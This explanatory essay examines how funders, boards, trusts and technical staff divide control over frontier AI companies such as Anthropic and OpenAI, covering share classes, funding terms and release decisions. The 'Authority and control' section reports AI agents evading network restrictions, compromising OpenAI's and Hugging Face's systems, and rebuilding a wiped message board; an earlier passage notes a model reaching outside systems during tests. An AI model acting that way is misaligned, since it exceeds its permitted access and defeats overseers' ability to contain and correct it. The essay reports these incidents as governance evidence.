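# Funders, researchers and engineers: who develops and controls frontier AI systems

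## Who does what in a frontier AI company?

A frontier AI company trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Building such a model takes far more money than the people with the skills to do it usually have, so several groups are involved. Funders supply money or computing power. Researchers decide what to try to make a model more capable or safer, and interpret the results. Engineers build and run the software and machines that training, testing and everyday use depend on. A board of directors and a group of executives stand between the funders and the technical staff (the researchers and engineers).

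### From the first budget to release

The work starts with raising money, and the sums have become very large. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, buyers paid about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology firms bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Before then, Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The board and senior executives decide how much to raise and on what terms, and funders decide whether to accept. Auditors check the accounts. A US company that sells shares to the public must also file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries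 a warning that the regulator has not vouched for its accuracy.

Much of the money goes on computing power from specialised chips in data centres, which AI companies mostly rent. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At that quarter's rate, revenue would take about thirteen years to cover the commitments, so the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast or funders keep paying. The suppliers include Amazon, SpaceX, and Google together with the chip designer Broadcom, according to a company announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Executives negotiate these deals. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a designated staff member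 called the Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with those rules.

Executives then divide the computing power among projects. Senior researchers propose how to use it, such as on a new model design or a new kind of training task, and usually test an idea on small models before a full-sized run. Companies publish much less about these choices than about releases. Meanwhile, engineers gather text, code and images, and researchers choose the mixture and filter out what they do not want. Lawyers advise on what the company may use.

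In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in this enormous collection. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. Engineers keep the machines running for weeks or months, and researchers check whether the model is improving as they expected. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no settled way of dealing with users, so post-training teaches it one. This typically uses example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards outputs graded highly by a person, a program or another model.

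Management can halt this stage for safety reasons as well as for cost or poor results. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI was also concerned by early evidence that a coming model named Astra might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

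Further testing confirmed this. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on severe risks, and that level requires stronger safeguards. In-house teams organise such tests, and outsiders take part largely at the company's invitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may" seek outside experts' input. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

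The release decision comes last. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board may reverse the decision. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the details may have changed.)

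Anthropic ties its decisions to a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company that elects most of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. At both companies, the chief executive ordinarily makes the decision, and the directors mostly become involved afterwards.

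Staff normally use a model before the public does, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages with separate safeguards. The formal sign-off also depends on smaller choices, many of which technical staff make. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the governance of frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

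The table shows roughly how the work is usually divided. The company pays for every step after the first with funders' money and its own revenue.

| Step | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Board and senior executives; funders accept or decline | Finance staff, lawyers, banks | Auditors, securities regulators |
| Buying computing power | Senior executives, with the board on the largest contracts | Purchasing staff, engineers, suppliers | Board, finance staff |
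| Choosing the research direction | Executives and senior researchers | Researchers and engineers | Other researchers, from trial results |
| Collecting data | Researchers, within limits that lawyers set | Engineers, outside contractors | Lawyers; courts if someone sues |
| Pretraining | Executives approve the run; researchers settle its design | Engineers and researchers | Technical staff who monitor the run |
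| Post-training | Researchers, following company policy on behaviour | Researchers, engineers, human graders | Safety and product teams |
| Testing | Safety teams and executives | Safety researchers, some outside evaluators | Internal safety group, sometimes outside reviewers |
| Release | Chief executive or a delegate | Engineers and product staff | Board |

### The kinds of funder

A donor gives money and receives no shares. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. A venture investor buys shares in a private company, hoping to sell them later for more. Investment firms of this general type, such as Altimeter Capital and Dragoneer, backed Anthropic before its public sale.

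A strategic investor is one that also sells to, buys from or competes with the company it invests in. Google does all three with Anthropic. It supplies chips and cloud computing, and its Gemini models compete with Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Google held about 14% of Anthropic's shares in mid-2026, and a contract capped its stake at 15%. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. Amazon, which Anthropic calls its primary cloud provider, held part of its stake as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The buyers in the $26.0 billion private sale were also chip makers and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Their shares carry almost no votes, so any influence they have must come mainly from something other than voting.

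Google DeepMind does not need to find its own investors because its parent company, Alphabet, can fund research from the profits of its other businesses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can both approve a budget and decide how to spend it without having to persuade anyone else.

Public shareholders buy their shares on a stock exchange. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic allotted up to 20% of its offering to retail investors (members of the public buying for themselves). Retail investors are numerous and each holds very little, so they are the funders least likely to affect any particular decision about a model.

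### Directors and executives

Funders rarely instruct technical staff directly. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business through other executives. Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the shareholders, elects most of those directors.

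Directors need not be AI specialists. In 2024 OpenAI named Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair of its board's safety committee, but the other members were a technology entrepreneur, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests for major releases, so the directors learn about a model largely from the people whose decisions they are supposed to oversee.

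A frontier AI company may also consist of several legal entities. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and another, an Irish company with its own board, responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice.

### Researchers and engineers

Researchers and engineers solve different problems. A researcher might ask whether a new training method makes a model better at long proofs, design an experiment to test it, and judge whether any improvement is real or due to chance. An engineer gets that experiment to run across thousands of chips, finds out why it crashed, and later makes the finished model fast and cheap enough to serve to millions of people.

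Research and engineering overlap heavily at frontier AI companies. Testing an idea about very large models takes a great deal of engineering, and a small software fault can look like a scientific finding. Several companies therefore give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". The Business Insider story *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2023 that the company did not want to sort people into researchers and engineers. Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. The title is also a poor guide to rank. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was Anthropic's chief product officer before he became a member of its technical staff.

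The distinction between researchers and engineers is still used to describe work. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets one of its thresholds at the point where AI could replace all of the company's "Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. A growing share of the workforce may be neither. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, although many of those jobs involve technical work for customers.

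One person can hold several of these roles. Anthropic's seven co-founders include its chief executive, chief compute officer, chief science officer and the leader of its interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to a photograph caption in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The seven together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, also became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Ordinary employees often own shares too, and Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. A safety researcher may therefore gain financially from the release they are assessing.

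### Authority and control

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever has the relevant information. If a chief executive must approve a release but cannot interpret the safety tests and always follows the testing team's advice, the team has real authority over the release, even though the executive has formal authority. An executive who understands the tests, or can get a second opinion, also has more of the real authority.

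Technical control is the practical ability to change, monitor, restrict or stop an AI system. An engineer with the right access may have it while a director does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from institutional control, which exists only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should use those technical means. Their account of the OpenAI incident shows how people can have the means to stop a system but lack the information to decide to use them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests, and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit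 in July. Had they understood, they could presumably have halted the tests sooner. Technical control was also incomplete, because the agents rebuilt a message board within days of OpenAI wiping it and restarting the tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that different people hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure to connect them. This seems overstated within companies, since the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic connect testers, executives and directors, and OpenAI has paused a training run. The conclusion fits outsiders better. For example, Anthropic's external reviewers may publish their disagreement with a Risk Report but cannot block a release.

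Asking who controls a frontier AI system therefore means asking several questions. Two are what investors can decide through their shares and what funders can obtain without votes. OpenAI's disputes over money, boards and staff offer evidence on both. Others are who can change a model's behaviour, whether funders need their own technical expertise to steer the work, and how much power researchers and engineers have, particularly once AI agents do more of their jobs. The last two are how this division of roles affects what companies build and who is accountable when a system causes harm.

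## What do investors' shares allow them to decide?

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Under the law of Delaware, the US state where Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large changes, such as a merger, a sale of nearly all the company's assets or an amendment to its charter (its basic rules). The directors have authority over the rest. Even an investor with every vote in an AI company could control a training run or a release decision only indirectly, by choosing the directors.

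Most frontier AI companies have weakened even this indirect power. Some give founders extra votes or sell shares that have no votes, and some let a body with no investors choose the directors. Anthropic has combined these methods in an unusually complicated way.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Classes A and N carry the same claim on profits. The other three carry none and exist only to allocate votes.

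| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the founders and other ordinary investors | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
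| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of any director whom the trust does not choose. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of this vote, so an investor with a tenth of them has 4.99%. If every Class A holder voted against the founders' company, they would lose by 0.2 percentage points. Selling more Class A shares does not change the split, so Anthropic can keep raising money without the founders losing their majority. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

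The founders' real majority is larger than 50.1%, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Those seven holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company and add at least four percentage points to the majority if the founders vote together.

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the trust fills the other four. One of the trust's choices needs additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders can therefore fill three seats without anyone else's support, but they cannot elect a majority.

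Amazon and Google had no part in electing any of the seven. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, all of it in Class N. At the $1.5 trillion value at which the company began trading, Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion but carried no general votes, which even a single $83 Class A share has. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares would generally gain votes that Amazon lacked. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

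The legal exception for Class N is narrow. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights. Amazon and Google could use this vote to help protect their investment from unfair treatment, but not to choose a research direction.

Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue over whether the directors balanced profit against the company's public purpose, provided that together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Winning would be hard, since Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Customers and members of the public cannot bring this kind of suit.

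Investors had slightly more formal authority before the public offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that holders of voting preferred shares (the kind that private investors usually buy) elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Under the new arrangement, outside investors cannot fill any seat against the founders' wishes.

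Investors seem to have agreed to this loss. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' special voting rights. The three founders of Palantir, a data analysis company, also have a special Class F, although theirs is designed to carry just under half of the votes. Shareholders who believed the founders were the main reason for Anthropic's value, or who mostly wanted a chance to sell, had good reasons to accept.

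### When founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can decide how to cast the LLC's votes. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

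If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Suppose the founders are deadlocked over a merger and Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%. The founders' company would cast 60% of its votes for the merger and 40% against, so the merger would win 60% of the whole general vote. The Class A holders would in effect decide the outcome, and an investor with a tenth of the Class A shares would in effect control 10% of the general vote instead of 4.99%.

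A deadlock should be rare while there are seven members, because seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely if a departure leaves an even number, or if the founders are choosing among several candidates for a board seat.

The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Founders can keep their say even if they sell or donate stock. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still take part in the controlling vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders. If that is correct, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote once only three founders were left.

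After the share lapses, Class A holders would have the entire general vote and could elect three directors. The trust would keep the other four seats, since its own share has no expiry date. That is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Public investors would then gain real influence, but their directors would be a minority on the board.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

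The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four is mainly known for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

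Neither investors nor founders can use their shares to vote on who becomes a trustee. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

So far, the trust's known influence consists mostly of choosing directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By October its other appointees on the board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, whom loops identified by process of elimination. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust was entitled to fill a majority of the seats, but its appointees held only three of the six that were occupied, and the charter at the time normally let the chief executive break a tie. By leaving the fourth seat empty for several months,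 the trustees had given up part of their formal authority.

The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of Anthropic's shares. The notice was presumably meant to give the trust's directors time to object. There is no publicly documented case of the trustees or their directors stopping a release, although an objection in a private board meeting might never become public.

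Popular AI reports that the S-1 explicitly denies trustees any power over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and replace the directors they elected. If those directors disagreed with the chief executive about a dangerous model, they could use the board's powers, including dismissal. A trustee who disagreed with the directors would first have to persuade enough other trustees to replace them.

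People have disputed for years whether others can overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic announced that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This criticism was reasonable, because a body that shareholders can abolish whenever they strongly object offers little protection in the disputes it exists to address.

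The charter in force just before the offering contained no such override. As loops explains, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any mechanism for removing the trust, loops inferred, must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trust to choose directors in particular ways.

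Mowshowitz reads the full S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees probably give that agreement through their Class E shares, since these vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI summarises as specified protections. If this is right, the public offering removed most of outside investors' power to threaten the trust, and the founders need their staff's support to overrule it. Employees would be a check on the founders if they cared more about the mission than the founders did. They would be a weaker check in a dispute over delaying a lucrative model, because many of them also own Class A shares.

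### How other companies divide the votes

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, and can remove them at any time. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft was the largest single shareholder but could not appoint any directors. New share sales reduce these percentages but do not affect the foundation's right to appoint directors.

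OpenAI's foundation has more formal authority than Anthropic's trust, because it controls all the seats on the company's board and no founders hold a majority of the general vote. But the foundation and the company had almost the same directors at the time of the restructuring, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been judging themselves. Anthropic's trustees are at least different people from the directors they elect.

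Mark Zuckerberg owns most of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the publicly traded Class A shares carry one. In 2025 this gave him about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the stock. He also runs the company, and because he holds most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot remove him without his consent. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he has to keep his shares to keep control.

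Elon Musk similarly runs SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, and holds most of its votes. xAI was originally a Nevada benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public good, but it gave up that status, according to reporting listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). No foundation or trust chooses its directors. An investor who wants xAI to change course has to persuade Musk or sell their shares.

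Outside investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind because it is a unit of Alphabet, whose executives set its budget and appoint its leader. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Google could do so without a shareholder vote because it owned all of DeepMind.

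| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | What outside investors can do with their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with the founders filling the other seats | Lose to the founders unless they are deadlocked or their share has lapsed |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them | Vote on some other matters, but not choose directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | Express disapproval |
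| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk, who is also chief executive | Express disapproval |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, as its parent company | Vote on Alphabet's board, where two founders hold a majority |

Outside investors in these companies currently cannot replace the leadership, even if they all vote together. At Meta and SpaceX, only the company's leader has that power. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it belongs to a body whose members are supposed to put the public purpose ahead of financial returns.

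### Should investors have so little say?

The usual argument for insulating a company's leaders from shareholders is that shareholders may demand quick profits at the expense of better long-term projects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* goes further and argues that the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law all push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. This causes trouble when a product harms people outside the company, which economists call a negative externality. If a model helps someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, most of the losses fall on people who own no Anthropic shares. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, but they collect the profits if nothing goes wrong, so they may gain financially by accepting a risk that is bad for the world.

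Regulation would be the usual remedy, but Anthropic's founders thought that laws did not yet constrain AI companies as they constrain makers of other powerful technologies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also believed that Anthropic had to succeed commercially to lead on safety, so they needed investors but did not want them to have the final say. Several US states and the European Union have since adopted rules for frontier models, which somewhat weakens the founders' argument about the law, although regulators take no part in most decisions about what to train or release.

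Critics reply that founders and trustees may be wrong, and that almost nobody can then remove them. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, gives the example of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Its owner, Unilever, had agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. The board's decision to stop sales in Israeli settlements led seven US states to divest almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they liked, however much it damaged Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". He saw the same flaw in OpenAI's original structure, in which a non-profit board controlled the business.

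Fried's example shows that guardians can impose large costs on investors, but not that they should never do so. If Anthropic's trustees forced the company to hold back a dangerous but profitable model, investors would lose money, but the trust would have served its purpose. Investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, and the price presumably reflected them. The harder problem is that neither investors nor the public can correct the guardians when they are mistaken.

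Popular AI is more worried about the public, because seven founders and a few trustees may determine for years what Claude will and will not do, who gets access to it, and how much risk is acceptable. More votes for shareholders would not obviously help, because shareholders do not represent the public either. Publishing the rules would help more. In October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to release the trust agreement and the voting agreement, because outsiders cannot judge whether a safeguard works without knowing who can disable it.

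Founders who are insulated from other investors also keep their own financial interest in the company. At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story, describes the founders' company as a way to insulate leaders from market forces, but the company can insulate them only from shareholders' votes. They still gain when the share price rises and need customers and capital. The trustees, who have no financial stake, are better placed to resist such incentives, but they have less information and are less involved in decisions.

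Share performance does little to settle the argument. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Companies with unequal votes can evidently produce good returns, but the unequal votes may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping control. Shareholder returns also don't measure harm to everyone else, and concern about that harm was Anthropic's reason for wanting the trust.

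The case for limiting investors' votes is good, but it supports Anthropic's trust better than it supports the founders' majority. The founders say they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if that is true today, it doesn't justify letting four of them, or later perhaps two, win any general vote for as long as they stay. A fixed expiry date with an option to renew would have kept much of the protection while making the founders justify their majority again.

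### What regulators found about strategic investors

Competition regulators have examined whether large technology companies gained control of AI developers by investing in them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents, which let them see terms the companies had not published.

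The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity and, in some cases, rights to a share of the developers' revenue. They also had rights to be consulted on decisions, control certain matters, or limit the developers' dealings with competitors. Some partners received sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. The staff warned that these terms might make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to obtain computing power and skilled workers. They did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law. Their findings describe the contracts as they stood before OpenAI and Anthropic reorganised, but they show why counting votes can understate an investor's position.

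The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with *material influence* can affect another's policy in ways that matter to its behaviour in the market. One with *de facto control* effectively determines that policy without a majority of the votes. A *controlling interest* normally means having a majority of the votes. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger, which the authority may then investigate.

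After reviewing the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI for more than a year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. The authority therefore had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger. It stressed that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

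In November 2024, the authority had found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google and Microsoft had each invested billions of dollars in an AI developer, and neither could elect the developer's board. Microsoft had more influence largely because OpenAI depended on it for computing power. OpenAI had begun to reduce that dependence in January 2025, which was one reason the authority did not find that Microsoft controlled it.

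## How can funders influence a company without votes?

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI largely because OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers. Other funders can use a company's needs in the same way, no matter who elects its directors. They can choose which company to back, pay in stages, supply or withhold chips, refuse the next request for money, or talk to the chief executive in private. A company can also put itself under pressure by promising to spend money it has not yet earned.

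### Choosing whom to fund, and when to stop

Funders have the most freedom before they commit any money. A funder who wants cautious AI development can back founders who already want it, and may never need to instruct them. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) describes a dinner in 2023, when Anthropic was raising $750 million, at which an investor saw Dario Amodei, the chief executive, become visibly frightened while talking about the risks of AI. This impressed the investor, who believed that language models would never succeed if people could not trust them. Many of Anthropic's early investors also had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible. When such investors later agree with a safety policy, it is hard to tell whether they influenced it or chose a company that was going to adopt it anyway.

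A funder's threat to skip the next funding round is stronger if the company is short of money and other funders would treat the refusal as a warning. Elon Musk's withdrawal of funding from OpenAI is the best-known example. Anthropic was much less vulnerable to this threat in 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a $30 billion round in February at a $380 billion valuation and a $65 billion round in May at a $965 billion valuation. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors by March, so it could probably have replaced almost any one of them. Amazon and Google would have been harder to replace because they also supply computing power.

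### Paying in stages

A funder that promises a large sum can release it gradually, as the company or the funder meets agreed conditions. This limits the funder's losses if the plan fails and gives the company a reason to meet the conditions. Several of Anthropic's largest funders have made such promises. The amounts below come from Fortune, Zinner and AllMind.

| Funder | Maximum promised | What releases the money | What remained |
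|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $40 billion | $10 billion at once, the rest on milestones | $10 billion after the November 2026 share sale |
| Amazon | $20 billion | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity | $15 billion at the end of June 2026 |
| AMD | $5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips | Up to $2.5 billion after the November share sale |

AMD's condition gives Anthropic's engineers a reason to make Claude run well on AMD's chips. Amazon's condition sets milestones that Amazon itself must meet, and Anthropic can draw more money as Amazon delivers more capacity. Anthropic has also agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services in ten years, so some of Amazon's investment will return to it as payment for computing. These conditions can affect which hardware Anthropic uses and how fast it expands, but they have no obvious bearing on what Claude should refuse to do.

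Funders also lose the influence that staged payments give them once they have paid. In November, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Both purchases counted towards earlier promises, so Anthropic received the money without having to meet the conditions that would otherwise have applied. Amazon's offer expires around May 2029, 30 months after the public offering.

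Lenders can also release money in stages. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, AI XPV Platform, which buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 portions as the racks go into service, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of it.

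### Suppliers that own shares

Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. It gains from selling equipment to Anthropic and from any rise in the share price, and loses heavily if Anthropic cannot pay the rent. Campbell and Pau, reporting for The Information, call the guarantee a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips. A supplier with this much at stake in Anthropic's growth would hurt itself by carrying out a threat against the company.

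Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately in November already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general voting rights, but their supply and financing contracts give suppliers rights over when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner describes these rights but cautions that they do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Zinner mentions no right to approve a model or change its behaviour.

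The starkest case is Anthropic's dependence on a competitor, SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029. After the first three months, the contract allows termination on 90 days' notice, according to AllMind. If SpaceX has that right as well as Anthropic, it could withdraw a large amount of computing power much faster than anyone could build a data centre to replace it. The threat is weaker because SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year in rent and because Anthropic also has contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although spare capacity on that scale might be hard to find at short notice.

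### Bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, may constrain it more than any individual funder does. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over those twelve months, slightly less than the amount due, even before paying staff and other costs.

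If Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to sell, it would lose the expected revenue but still owe an average of $5.9 billion a month. This pressure exists no matter who holds the votes, because founders who want to keep control of the company also need to keep it solvent. Anthropic faced a smaller version of this problem in June 2026, when a US export-control order led it to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers for 18 days while most of its computing bills presumably continued.

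As AllMind points out, Anthropic's safety policy allows it to pause development. The share sale made a pause more affordable. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale after fees, enough to cover the commitments for about twenty months at the coming year's rate. It could therefore easily afford a short delay, but a pause of several years would be much harder unless suppliers agreed to renegotiate. Suppliers that also own Anthropic shares or guarantee its debts would have some reason to agree.

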